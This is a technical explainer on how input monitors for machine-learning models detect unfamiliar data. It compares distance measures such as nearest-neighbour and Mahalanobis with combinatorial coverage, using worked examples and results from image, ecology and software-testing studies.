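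This method assumes very little about the shape of the training data, but the monitor has to store all of it. A million examples with 1,024 features each take up about 4 gigabytes. The search is fast, and Sun and colleagues cite software that takes milliseconds even with billions of images.

### Mahalanobis distance and unusual combinations

Mahalanobis distance replaces the stored examples with a summary. The summary consists of the mean μ of the training data and its covariance matrix S, which records how much each feature varies and how closely each pair of features varies together. The distance of x from the mean is

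D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)]

where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row and S⁻¹ is the inverse of S. Many papers leave out the square root, which doesn't change the order of the scores. If the features are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, D is simply the Euclidean distance from the mean.

Suppose there are two features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. A training example with a high value for one feature then usually has a high value for the other. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the centre in Euclidean terms, but not in Mahalanobis terms:

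| Point | Euclidean distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | √8 = 2.83 | (4 − 7.2 + 4) / 0.19 = 4.21 | 2.05 |
| (2, −2) | √8 = 2.83 | (4 + 7.2 + 4) / 0.19 = 80 | 8.94 |

The training data forms a long, thin cloud along the diagonal where the two features are equal. Its variance is 1.9 along the cloud and 0.1 across it. A distance of 2.83 is therefore about two standard deviations along the cloud but almost nine across it.

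Neither value in (2, −2) is unusual by itself. If the features are normally distributed, about one example in 20 is at least that far from the mean on any given feature. Only the combination is unusual, so checking one feature at a time would miss it. Mahalanobis distance detects it because it accounts for the correlation between the features. Nearest-neighbour distance would also detect it, since a large training set has many examples near (2, 2) and almost none near (2, −2).

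Hashemi and colleagues compared monitors on a network that classifies small photographs into ten classes, such as cars and birds. They set each monitor to accept 90% of the familiar images that the network classified correctly, then tested the monitors on traffic signs, which belong to none of the ten classes. A monitor that checked whether each neuron was within its usual range detected 19% of the signs, while one that used Mahalanobis distance on the same layer detected 57%. On images from a set with 100 other classes, the figures were 3% and 25%, so modelling correlation helped a great deal but still left most of those images undetected.

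A single mean is a poor summary if the training data forms several clusters. If cats form one cluster and trucks another, the overall mean lies in the empty space between them, and an input at that point would have a distance of zero. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), the origin of most current Mahalanobis detectors, gives each class c its own mean μ꜀ and uses the distance to the closest one:

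D²(x) = min꜀ (x − μ꜀)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ꜀)

Using a separate mean for each class requires labels for the training data but not for the new input. All classes share one covariance matrix, so the method treats them as ellipsoids with the same shape and size but different centres. With 1,000 classes and 1,024 features, the means and the matrix take up about 8 megabytes, far less than a nearest-neighbour detector's stored examples. A single mean, as in *TrustMix* (2026), is an option for models that don't sort inputs into classes.

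### Irrelevant features and many dimensions

Every irrelevant feature adds noise to a distance. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 independent features, each with variance 1, but only one of them matters. The squared Euclidean distance between two ordinary examples is 2,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 89. If a new input is five standard deviations above the mean on the feature that matters, this adds only about 24 to the average squared distance, well under one standard deviation. With 10 features, the average would be 20 and the standard deviation about 9, so the same increase would be more than two standard deviations.

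Distances also become more alike as the number of features grows. In this example, the standard deviation of the squared distance is 45% of the average with 10 features but only 4.5% with 1,000. The nearest neighbour is then barely closer than a randomly chosen training example. Real features are usually correlated, which makes the problem less severe than their number suggests.

Mahalanobis distance corrects for scale and correlation, but it doesn't discount irrelevant features, because it counts a standard deviation equally in every direction. Its covariance matrix is also hard to estimate. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) lists this as a main limitation, along with the assumption that the data is roughly elliptical. For 1,024 features, the matrix has 524,800 distinct entries. If there are fewer training examples than features, the matrix has no inverse, so the formula can't be applied directly. If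 there are only slightly more, some directions will show almost no variation by chance, and the formula will give them very large weights. A common remedy is shrinkage, which moves the estimate part of the way towards a simpler matrix.

Another remedy is to remove some directions before measuring distance. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) used principal component analysis to keep only the directions in which the training data varies most. On convolutional networks, a standard design for images, this improved the Mahalanobis detector in 50 comparisons and worsened it in 14.

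However, a direction with little variation may be the one that reveals an unusual combination. In the two-feature example, keeping only the long direction of the cloud would put (2, −2) exactly at the centre. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) addresses this with a detector called PRISM, which calculates a Mahalanobis distance in the directions it keeps and multiplies it by the squared length of the part it discards. In their tests, the product separated familiar from unfamiliar images better on average than either number alone.

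### Why image monitors use a network's internal features

A colour photograph of 442 by 500 pixels consists of 663,000 numbers. Most of them may change if the camera moves slightly, whereas a faraway pedestrian affects only a few. The distance between raw pixels therefore mostly reflects position and lighting. Detectors usually compare a network's internal numbers instead, commonly those of the second-to-last layer. Training has made these numbers more sensitive to differences that matter for the task than to others. There are also far fewer of them. The DataEval tutorial *Monitor shifts in operational data*, for example, reduces each photograph to 128 numbers.

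However, if the network represents a truck by the same numbers in daylight and at night, no distance calculated from those numbers can distinguish the two conditions. Earlier layers preserve more detail about texture and colour, so their outputs may change when those of the last layers do not. Krumpl and colleagues used known OOD images to fit weights to the layers of several networks. Early layers received the most weight for some tissue slides, middle layers for endoscopy, and late layers for everyday photographs. The best weights also depended on which OOD images were used to fit them, which is a problem for a monitor that has to detect unexpected inputs.

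In one audit of surveillance video, the choice of features mattered far more than the choice of distance formula. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) fitted a nearest-neighbour detector and a Mahalanobis detector to normal frames and measured their AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal frame scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The detectors achieved 0.707 and 0.704 respectively when the test frames came from the same dataset as the training frames, but only 0.505 and 0.497 when they came from a different dataset. The paper attributes the drop to features that mainly encoded the appearance of a particular scene.

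Even good features may need rescaling. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) studied why the Mahalanobis detector works well on some image classifiers and badly on others. An image's features form a vector, and in many networks the length of this vector varies much more than the method's assumptions allow. Images with short vectors then get low distance scores whether or not they are familiar. Simple synthetic images, such as a plain black one, often have short vectors. On one network, the standard detector accepted at least 10% of the images in 14 of 17 tests with such synthetic images. After Müller and Hein scaled every vector to length 1, as Sun and colleagues had done for nearest neighbours, it accepted fewer than 10% in all 17 tests.

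### How well distance-based detectors perform

Müller and Hein tested their change on 44 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each classifier, they set the threshold to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, then measured the share of images from five OOD datasets that it also accepted. This share averaged 52.7% using the classifier's own confidence as the score, 48.9% using nearest neighbours, 42.5% using standard Mahalanobis distance and 34.9% using Mahalanobis distance with scaled vectors.

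Krumpl and colleagues (September 2026) compared PRISM and 22 existing detectors on a wider range of images, from ten everyday, medical and industrial classification tasks. The table gives the average AUROC as a percentage, so 50 is chance.

| Detector | Everyday | Medical | Industrial | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's confidence | 81.5 | 57.8 | 73.1 | 70.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 86.0 | 75.5 | 92.5 | 84.7 |
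| Mahalanobis | 80.8 | 83.5 | 95.3 | 86.5 |
| Mahalanobis, scaled vectors | 87.2 | 84.1 | 96.1 | 89.1 |
| PRISM | 90.4 | 94.9 | 96.6 | 93.9 |

All the distance-based detectors in the table did far better overall than the classifier's confidence, mainly because of the medical and industrial images. But the averages hide some failures. On endoscopy images, nearest neighbours scored 51.1, practically chance, and the classifier's confidence scored 40.0, so the classifier tended to be more confident about unfamiliar images than familiar ones. PRISM scored 92.6 on the same task. PRISM's designers ran the tests that show its lead, although they used one default configuration throughout and fitted PRISM without OOD images.

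Other comparisons put nearest neighbours ahead of Mahalanobis distance. In 2022, Sun and colleagues found that nearest neighbours had a miss rate of 29% on a small classifier, compared with 38% for Mahalanobis distance. *COMBOOD* (2026) also found nearest neighbours more accurate on features from the second-to-last layer. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's results suggest why the rankings disagree. They compared 22 scores and found that the best ones depended on the geometry of the network's features and on how different the OOD images were from the training data. Scaling the vectors improved Mahalanobis distance in 93% of comparisons on one small network. The scaled version was still rarely among the best detectors on that network, but on ImageNet it was the best more often than any other score. An engineer would therefore need to test several detectors on the model that the monitor will protect,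 rather than rely on the winner of a published benchmark.

The difficulty of the out-of-distribution images matters at least as much as the detector. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek et al., 2026) collects 655 photographs that ImageNet's creators had mistakenly put into one of the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, under the label "electric ray". Human annotators checked that each photograph showed something outside all 1,000 classes. The team tested 21 detectors on eight classifiers.

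Mahalanobis variants were the best detectors for six of the eight classifiers, but even the best pairing of classifier and detector missed 64.4% of the photographs. One of the strongest classifiers, with scaled Mahalanobis distance, missed 65.0%, compared with 16.9% on NINCO, an earlier benchmark. Many of the new images closely resemble a known class, which makes them harder to detect. Rozumnyi and colleagues also suggest that earlier benchmarks took their OOD images from other sources, so a detector might respond to differences in style unrelated to the object.

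Both 2026 benchmarks define an out-of-distribution (OOD) image as one whose correct class was absent from training. A familiar vehicle in unfamiliar weather would not count as OOD, so these results are weak evidence of how well a distance-based monitor would detect new conditions.

### Comparing a window with the training set

The simplest way to score a window is to average the distances of its inputs, as DataEval's nearest-neighbour check does. This works when many inputs are far from the training data, but it would largely miss the Celsius readings, most of which are close to some training example. Detecting them requires comparing the distribution of values in the window with the distribution in the training data.

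The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one feature at a time. Let F(v) be the share of training examples with a value of at most v, and G(v) the same share for the window. The test uses the largest gap between them:

KS = maxᵥ |F(v) − G(v)|

In the roadside camera example, the share of night-time frames rises from a tenth to a half. If every night frame is darker than every daytime frame, then F is 0.1 and G is 0.5 at a brightness between the two groups, so KS is 0.4. The test uses KS and the number of examples to calculate how likely such a large gap would be if both sets came from the same distribution.

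Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far apart the values are. For one feature, it is the total area between the curves F and G. This equals the smallest average distance the values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If daytime frames are on average 100 units brighter than night frames, the camera's Wasserstein distance is 0.4 × 100 = 40. If the difference were 200 units, the Wasserstein distance would be 80, but KS would still be 0.4.

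Monitors usually apply Wasserstein distance to single features too. It can also be calculated over all features jointly, but that takes much more computation. The Fréchet distance reduces the computation by fitting a normal distribution to each dataset and calculating the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used it, together with other measures, to sort their out-of-distribution datasets into near, middle and far groups.

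Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all features jointly. It starts from a kernel k(x, y), a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical examples and, in the usual choice, falls towards 0 as they move apart. If x and x′ are random training examples and y and y′ are random inputs from the window, then

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

If both sets have the same distribution, examples are as similar between the sets as within them, and the result is 0. To check whether a positive value could be due to chance, a monitor can combine the two sets, split the combined set at random many times, and count how often a split gives a value at least as large.

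The earlier example with two correlated features shows the difference between comparing features one at a time and comparing them jointly. Suppose the features follow a normal distribution, and their correlation changes from 0.9 in the training data to −0.9 in the window. Each feature still has mean 0 and variance 1, so KS and the one-feature Wasserstein distance are zero apart from sampling noise. But with the kernel exp(−d(x, y)²/2), the average similarity is 0.417 within each set and 0.333 between them, so MMD² is 0.417 + 0.417 − 0.667 = 0.167.

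A joint comparison gives a single number, which doesn't show what changed. DataEval recommends testing features one at a time when an operator needs to know which of them drifted, and using MMD when the change may involve several together. But for images, even a list of drifted features means little to an operator, because "feature 80" of a neural network has no obvious meaning.

The tutorial compared 5,717 training images with 5,823 others from the same collection, using both approaches as well as nearest neighbours and a classifier trained to tell the two sets apart. None of the four detectors reported drift. After the tutorial added random noise to the second set, all four did. The average nearest-neighbour distance rose from 5.06 to 5.56, and the single-feature test flagged all 128 features.

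In another demonstration, only the last 60% of the images were noisy, and the detectors were applied to five consecutive windows of more than 1,000 images each. MMD² was below 0.006 in the first two windows and around 0.1 in the other three, which showed roughly when the noise began. But noise that alters every feature is easy to detect, so the demonstration doesn't show how the detectors would compare on a change that affects only combinations of features.

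## What does each measure miss that the other catches?

A small invented example shows where the two measures disagree. Suppose a pump has one sensor for speed and one for vibration, and a model has trained on eight readings, written as (speed, vibration):

(1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2), (5.5, 5.5), (6, 6), (8, 8), (8, 9), (9, 9)

The pump vibrates more when it runs faster, so the readings lie close to a diagonal line.

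The coverage measure splits each feature at 5 into low and high. Both features have low and high values in the training data, but only two of the four combinations occur: low speed with low vibration, and high speed with high vibration. The distance measure is the Euclidean distance from a new reading to the nearest training reading. No training reading is more than 1 from its nearest neighbour, so 1 is a reasonable threshold. Four new readings then arrive.

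| New reading | Speed, vibration | Pair in training data? | Distance to nearest reading | Within threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | low, low | Yes | 0.71 | Yes |
| (4.5, 1) | low, low | Yes | 2.5 | No |
| (5.5, 4.8) | high, low | No | 0.7 | Yes |
| (9, 1) | high, low | No | 5.7 | No |

Both measures accept (1.5, 1.5) and reject (9, 1). The pump has run at a speed of 9 before and has vibrated at 1 before, so checking each sensor separately would not flag (9, 1).

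Coverage misses (4.5, 1) because the low bin extends to 5, while the low speeds in the training data stop at 2. Bins without outer limits make this worse. If a fault produced the reading (40, 40), coverage would classify it as high speed with high vibration, a familiar pair, even though it is 44 from the nearest training reading.

The alarm for (5.5, 4.8) occurs only because of where the bin edge happens to fall. The reading differs from (5.5, 5.5) by only 0.7 in vibration, and moving the edge from 5 to 4.7 would remove the alarm.

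Narrower bins solve only one of the two problems. With nine bins of width 1 for each feature, a check on single values would catch (4.5, 1), since no training speed lies between 4 and 5. But the eight training readings would then cover only 8 of the 81 pairs of bins, so coverage would still reject (5.5, 4.8) and would also reject (1.5, 2.2), which is only 0.54 from a training reading.

### When distance dilutes a real gap

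When inputs have more than two factors, a new input can be close to a training example and still contain multiple unfamiliar combinations of values. Suppose 20 factors describe each image, and a new image matches a training image on 19 of them. The Hamming distance between the two is 1, the smallest possible for images that differ. But the remaining factor is in 19 of the 190 pairs of factors, and the new image's combinations of values for all 19 pairs may be missing from the training data.

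Hamming distance can miss a new value when only one factor changes. Suppose the training set has 1,000 images, and the factors are independent on-off conditions, each on in half of the images. An ordinary new image then typically differs from its nearest training image on three factors, and about 98% of ordinary images differ on at least two. Now suppose an image matches a training image on every factor except one, which has a third value that never occurred in training. Its Hamming distance is only 1, so it looks more familiar than nearly all the ordinary images, although 10% of its pairs of values are new. A check for new single values would also catch this image, but it would fail if the value had occurred in training only alongside values other than those in the new image.

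Counting gives a general limit, worked out here rather than taken from a published paper. Let an input have k factors, and let d be its Hamming distance to the nearest training row. The two agree on k − d factors. Any t-way interaction made up entirely of those factors occurs in that row, so the training data covers it. There are C(k − d, t) such interactions, which leaves

uncovered interactions ≤ C(k, t) − C(k − d, t)

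For 20 factors, the limits are as follows.

| Distance to nearest row | Two-way interactions that may be new | Three-way interactions that may be new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 of 190 (10%) | 171 of 1,140 (15%) |
| 2 | 37 of 190 (19%) | 324 of 1,140 (28%) |
| 5 | 85 of 190 (45%) | 685 of 1,140 (60%) |
| 10 | 145 of 190 (76%) | 1,020 of 1,140 (89%) |

These are maximums, and the actual number can be as low as zero. In the animal example, the fox and the otter both had a Hamming distance of 1, which allows at most two new pairs when there are three factors. The fox had two new pairs and the otter had one.

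Coverage guarantees even less about distance. If the training data contains one of the input's t-way interactions, some row must agree with the input on those t factors, so the nearest row differs from it on at most k − t of the k factors. With 20 factors and t = 2, that limit is 18, and an input can reach it even when all its pairs are covered. This happens if the training data consists of 190 rows, one for each pair of factors, and each row matches the input only on its pair.

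### New values and new combinations in ecology

Ecologists face a similar problem when they fit a model to the climate in places where a species has been recorded, then use it to predict where the species could live on another continent or in a future climate. The new climate may include a value outside the training range (range novelty), or a new combination of values that are each within range (combination novelty). In the pump example, (40, 40) is range novelty and (9, 1) is combination novelty.

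*Here be dragons* (Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber, 2014) introduced ExDet (extrapolation detection), a tool that distinguishes between the two. Bouchet's version in the programming language R, *R/ExDet.R*, shows the calculation. It first measures how far each feature lies outside its training range, as a fraction of that range's width, then adds the fractions and gives the total a negative sign. The reading (40, 40) is 31 above the top of the training range on both features, and each range is 8 wide, so the score is −(31/8 + 31/8) = −7.75.

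If every feature is within its range, the score is instead the input's squared Mahalanobis distance from the training mean, divided by the largest squared distance in the training data. A score between 0 and 1 means that the input is no farther from the mean than the farthest training example, and a score above 1 indicates a new combination of feature values. The four pump readings, in table order, score 0.53, 16.0, 0.72 and 94.2. ExDet therefore rejects (4.5, 1), which coverage missed, and accepts (5.5, 4.8), which coverage rejected because of the bin edge.

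The range check is useful because Mahalanobis distance can rate a reading far outside the training range as less unusual than an unfamiliar combination of in-range values. The squared distance is 166 for (40, 40) but 330 for (9, 1), because (40, 40) lies in the direction in which speed and vibration normally rise together. ExDet misses (4, 4), which lies in the empty space between two clusters, 2.1 from the nearest training reading, but scores only 0.06 because it is close to the mean. Coverage also accepts this reading, so only the nearest-neighbour distance catches it.

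Unfamiliar combinations of values can be a larger problem than values outside the training range. Mesgaran and colleagues fitted a model of an Australian shrub, *Acacia cyclops*, and compared the model's training climates with those of the rest of the world. A check of ranges alone would have passed 10,785 locations, because every climate variable was within its training range, but 6,617 of them (61%) had combinations that broke the usual correlations.

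The proportions vary from case to case, however. *High‐resolution distribution modeling of a threatened short‐range endemic plant* found mostly range novelty, typically on the highest ground, where soils and landforms differed from those in the training areas. *Assessing cetacean surveys throughout the Mediterranean Sea* found more extrapolation for combinations of variables than for single ones. It also mapped how much of the survey data came from environmental conditions similar to those at each location. Such data were especially sparse for the northern Adriatic and the Tunisian Plateau, although most of the extrapolation was elsewhere. Those two areas resemble the reading (4, 4), which lies inside the range of the training data but far from most of it.

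Coverage can separate the two kinds of novelty through the choice of t. One-way coverage finds new values, as long as the outer bins have limits, and two-way coverage finds new pairs of familiar values. Pairs can also be checked without bins. *The global distribution and drivers of wood density* reduced its environmental variables to 22 components, drew the smallest convex outline around the training data for each of the 231 pairs of components, and checked whether each place on land fell inside. For the pump, such an outline would include (4, 4) and exclude (4.5, 1), (9, 1) and, by only 0.13, (5.5, 4.8). A harmless reading can therefore fall just outside an outline, as it can with bins.

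### Coverage and similarity in software test suites

Software testers have compared the two measures directly, because a good set of tests should include many combinations and avoid near-duplicates. This is indirect evidence for monitoring, because the studies measure the distances between tests, whereas a monitor measures how far a new input is from the training data. The studies also count bugs in code or combinations tried, rather than a model's errors.

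Bryce, Colbourn and Kuhn, in *Finding Interaction Faults Adaptively using Distance-Based Strategies*, compared two methods of choosing tests one at a time. One picked the test with the most untried combinations, and the other picked the test with the greatest Hamming distance to its nearest earlier test. The limit above relates these two quantities. The table shows how many tests each method needed to find every fault in a simulated program with ten inputs.

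| Faults | Most untried combinations | Greatest Hamming distance | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way | 15 | 25 | 441 |
| Three-way | 35 | 90 | 2,340 |
| Four-way | 66 | 263 | 4,977 |

In a sample run, the first ten tests from each method covered 93% of all pairs. But covering every four-way combination took 144 tests with the coverage method and 554 with the distance method. The distance method spreads tests out, which covers most combinations quickly but leaves a few untested for a long time.

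The simulation favoured coverage somewhat because its faults were randomly chosen combinations. In a second simulation, with ten on-off inputs, the two methods performed about equally. Coverage needed 25 tests to find the three-way faults and 46 to find the four-way faults, while distance needed 27 and 39. Bryce and colleagues also tested 41 faulty versions of a module from an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Both methods worked well for two-way faults in the module, but results for more complex faults were mixed, probably because those faults clustered around the same few values.

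Choosing tests by distance alone can leave gaps, as a small example in *Distance-integrated Combinatorial Testing* (Choi, Artho and colleagues, 2016) shows. The example involves testing software on several processors, networks, operating systems and browsers. Eleven tests chosen for coverage included every possible pair of settings. Eleven tests chosen for Hamming distance alone included 68% of the pairs and never used two of the four browsers. Hamming distance counts any change of browser as one difference, so switching between the same two browsers scored as well as trying a new one.

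Choi and colleagues then used distance only to break ties between tests that added equally many new pairs. Across 55 models of software, this raised three-way coverage by about 5% and four-way coverage by about 11%, compared with choosing tests for pairs alone. So distance carried information about larger combinations that counting pairs left out. Choosing tests by distance alone took about 84 tests on average to cover all pairs, compared with 36 for the combined method. The study did not measure how many faults any of these tests found.

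Other researchers use distance because counting large combinations takes a lot of computation. *Bypassing the Combinatorial Explosion* (2012) picks software configurations that differ as much as possible, because these probably cover more combinations. *Test Set Diameter* (2015) found that diverse test sets could match the fault coverage of random ones with 27 to 45% fewer tests. The method also tended to select large inputs early, which may explain part of the reduction. *Combinatorial Coverage and Distance Measurements of Test Sets*, by Simos, Leithner and colleagues, describes a tool that reports both coverage and distance, and uses distance to compare test sets with identical coverage.

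The largest comparison is *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026). Qin, Cui and colleagues calculated ten measures for 295,624 test suites for eight programs, and then R², the share of the variation in faults found that each measure accounts for. The table gives the average R² over 32 scenarios, for suites of random tests and for suites whose tests were deliberately spread out.

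| Measure | Random suites | Spread-out suites |
|---|---|---|
| Three-way coverage | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Average distance between all tests | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| Average distance to the nearest few tests | 0.39 | 0.57 |

Coverage ranked first overall, and three-way coverage worked best. Two-way coverage worked less well because test suites soon included nearly all pairs, which made the suites hard to tell apart. Four-way coverage was less sensitive because there were so many combinations.

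The comparison probably overstates coverage's advantage. Suites ranged from 2 to 50 tests, and larger suites both find more faults and cover more combinations. The average distance between random tests stays about the same regardless of suite size, so it could hardly have predicted the number of faults. The other distance measures may even have predicted faults in the opposite direction to the one intended. As a suite grows, its tests become more crowded, so the distance to the nearest test falls while the number of faults found rises. R² would still be high because it ignores the direction of a relationship. Comparing suites of equal size would be more informative. Coverage also had an advantage in three of the eight programs, where a fault counted as found once a test included one of the combinations known to trigger it.

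Three-way coverage took about 770 times as long to compute as the average distance between tests. This difference matters less for a monitor, which builds its table of training interactions only once.

### Would a better distance make coverage redundant?

The pump example supports the objection that a good joint distance makes coverage redundant. Nearest-neighbour distance and ExDet both reject (4.5, 1) and (9, 1) and accept (5.5, 4.8), so coverage adds only a false alarm. In the earlier Mahalanobis example, distance also detected an unusual pair of ordinary values without any bins. The objection seems right for a few continuous features and plenty of data.

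Joint distances are harder to define for categorical factors, but they exist. Seldon's *Mahalanobis Distance*, part of the documentation for a monitoring package, describes a method that calculates distances between categories from how they occur together with the other variables, then converts the categories to points in Euclidean space, where Mahalanobis distance applies.

Mahalanobis distance may barely change when a combination of uncommon conditions is missing from the training data. Suppose snow appears in 10% of training images, and so does evening. If the two are independent, about 1% of images show both, which is 1,000 images in a training set of 100,000. An image of snow in the evening then has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 18 on these two factors. If instead no training image shows both, the correlation is slightly negative, at −0.11, and the squared distance is 20.25. The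 score hardly differs between 1,000 examples and none, whereas two-way coverage changes from present to absent. Hamming distance does little better, since a snowy evening may differ on just one factor from a snowy noon in the training data.

Correlations also describe only pairs of features, so they can miss a new combination of three. Suppose three on-off factors appear in the training data in only four combinations, in equal numbers: (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). Each factor is on half the time, and no two are correlated. The row (1, 1, 1) is new, but its Mahalanobis distance from the mean is the same as that of every training row. Two-way coverage also misses it, because each of its pairs occurs in training, but three-way coverage catches it.

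A common reply to the objection is that coverage also shows what is missing, because the set difference that Lanus and colleagues count for SDCC is the list of missing combinations. For (9, 1), the missing combination is high speed with low vibration.

Distance measures can also partly explain why an input is unfamiliar. According to the manual page for GRASS GIS's *r.exdet*, another version of the tool, ExDet can report the variable whose removal would reduce the Mahalanobis distance most. This works when one variable accounts for most of the distance. For (9, 1), removing either speed or vibration reduces the squared distance from 330 to about 1.5, so the tool would have to pick one of two features whose values are unusual only in combination. A nearest-neighbour monitor can show the closest training example, but an operator would still have to work out which differences matter.

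Coverage adds to distance by detecting missing combinations of categories and explaining what is unfamiliar about an input. But the quality of its explanations depends on the bins. It also describes (5.5, 4.8) as "high speed with low vibration", although that reading is nearly identical to one in the training data. Coverage also can't identify a condition that nobody listed as a factor. If smoke fills a camera's view and no factor records smoke, every combination may look familiar, and only a distance based on the image itself might detect the change.

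## Can coverage and distance be merged into one measure?

Researchers have merged the two measures by starting from either one. Some calculate coverage on learned features, so that nobody has to list the factors. Others start from a distance and use it to sort inputs into covered and uncovered. Several of these researchers wanted to check whether a test set was varied enough, which requires a different kind of score from monitoring.

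### Coverage in a learned space

In the pump example, coverage failed because it binned speed and vibration separately, while the readings lay along a diagonal. Suppose the monitor instead bins the sum and the difference of the two values. The sum bins are 5 wide, starting at zero, and the difference bins are 4 wide, with one running from −2 to 2. All the training readings have a difference between −2 and 2, and none has a sum between 5 and 10.

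| Reading | Speed + vibration | Speed − vibration | Pair of bins in training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 3 | 0 | Yes |
| (4.5, 1) | 5.5 | 3.5 | No |
| (5.5, 4.8) | 10.3 | 0.7 | Yes |
| (9, 1) | 10 | 8 | No |
| (4, 4) | 8 | 0 | No |

Coverage now agrees with nearest-neighbour distance on all five readings. It also rejects (40, 40), whose sum is 80. These axes and bins are hand-picked, though, and with more than a few features an algorithm would have to find them.

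Metric learning is one way to do this. It looks for a transformation that moves training examples of the same class closer together and examples of different classes further apart. The usual linear methods learn a matrix L and replace each example x with Lx. The distance between two examples is then

d(x, y) = √[(x − y)ᵀ LᵀL (x − y)]

This is the Mahalanobis formula with LᵀL in place of S⁻¹. Unlike S⁻¹, LᵀL comes from the labels, so a feature irrelevant to the classes can get a weight close to zero.

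Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification*, calculated coverage after such a transformation. They used six public datasets of between 178 and 3,810 examples, on subjects such as wine, rice grains and breast cancer. For each dataset, they did the following:

1. They transformed the features with each of three metric-learning methods.
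2. They divided each dimension into five bins using k-means, a clustering algorithm.
3. They split the data at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing, ten times, and trained three kinds of classifier on each split.
4. They separated the test examples that the classifier got right from those it got wrong, and calculated an SDCC for each group with t = 2, 3 and 4.

Cody and Freeman took a larger gap between the two SDCCs to mean that coverage predicts errors better. Six datasets and three values of t give 18 comparisons. The best of the three learned spaces had a larger gap than the original features in 10 of them and tied in five. The original features had the larger gap in the other three, all on the rice data.

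Two choices make the learned spaces look better than they would in deployment. First, the three methods learned from the whole dataset, including the test examples and their labels, so a test example's position depended partly on its own correct answer, which a monitor would not have. Second, Cody and Freeman picked the best method separately for each comparison, whereas an engineer would have to choose a method before seeing the errors. If the learned spaces were really no different from the original, three independent attempts at the 5% significance level would produce a false win about 7% of the time, which is too rare to explain ten wins.

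Group size is a more serious problem. The study calculated SDCC as the share of the training data's interactions that a group lacks, because measuring the difference in this direction had correlated better with errors in earlier work. A small group, like a small window, lacks more of these interactions simply because it has fewer cases. On the breast cancer data, the decision tree was right 92% of the time, so it made about 9 errors in 114 test cases. An interaction that occurs in 5% of cases has a 63% chance of being absent from 9 random cases, but only a 0.5% chance of being absent from the other 105. Even errors scattered at random would therefore produce a large gap in SDCC between the incorrect and correct predictions.

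The study does not control for this, and two of its findings look like effects of group size. The gap nearly vanished only for the decision tree on the yeast data, where accuracy was 48% and the two groups were almost equal in size. The gap also tended to grow with accuracy, from which Cody and Freeman conclude that coverage predicts errors better for more accurate classifiers. But more accurate classifiers also make fewer errors, so the error group is smaller.

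Group size could also affect the comparison between spaces, even though both used the same test examples. Rarer interactions are more likely to be missing from the smaller group, so a transformation can widen the gap just by spreading the data over rarer interactions. Comparing the errors with an equally large random sample of correct predictions would remove most of this effect. Without that control, the ten wins are weak evidence that metric learning helps.

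Like principal component analysis, metric learning can discard the direction that reveals an unusual combination. If the pump model's task is to tell slow running from fast, the sum of speed and vibration is enough to separate the classes, so metric learning need not preserve the difference between speed and vibration. Without that difference, the reading (9, 1) would look familiar, because its sum of 10 is close to the 11 of a training reading.

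### Coverage by radius

*Identifying Insufficient Data Coverage for Ordinal Continuous-Valued Attributes* (Asudeh, Shahbazi and colleagues, 2021) defines coverage without bins, to avoid arbitrary edges such as an age limit that makes a 35-year-old young and a 36-year-old old. In this definition, a dataset covers a new input q if at least k training examples lie within a distance ρ of q.

This is the same as putting a threshold on nearest-neighbour distance. At least k examples lie within ρ exactly when the k-th nearest one does, so q is covered if

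rₖ(q) ≤ ρ

The distance check in the pump example is the case where k = 1 and ρ = 1. With k = 2, the harmless reading (5.5, 4.8) would be uncovered because its second-nearest training reading is 1.3 away.

For k, Asudeh and colleagues follow a rule of thumb that a group needs 20 to 50 members before anyone can draw conclusions about it, and they mostly use 30. For ρ, they suggest first scaling every feature to run from 0 to 1. If n training examples were spread evenly over d features, a region of volume k/n would contain k of them on average. Making the region c times larger, with c = 2 for example, gives

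ρ = (1/√π) × [c k Γ(d/2 + 1) / n]^(1/d)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With 10,000 examples and k = 30, ρ is 0.044 for two features but 0.44 for eight. So with eight features, two examples can count as similar even if they differ by over 40% of a feature's whole range. Another option is to decide what share of the feature space should count as uncovered, such as 10%, and search for the ρ that produces it.

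The method can warn about new inputs as well as audit a dataset. When there are more than two features, Asudeh and colleagues label random points in the feature space as covered or uncovered, then train a classifier to reproduce those labels. They keep doubling the number of points until the classifier is wrong on no more than 1% of the space. The deployed system can then check new inputs using only the classifier, without the training data.

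However, errors on even 1% of the space can matter a great deal. In a dataset of half a million US flights, more than 98% of the space was uncovered, yet all 200 flights in a test sample were covered because real flights are concentrated in the remaining 2%. A classifier that is wrong on 1% of the space could misjudge half of the region where almost all real inputs fall. Searching the training data for neighbours avoids this problem but requires storing the data.

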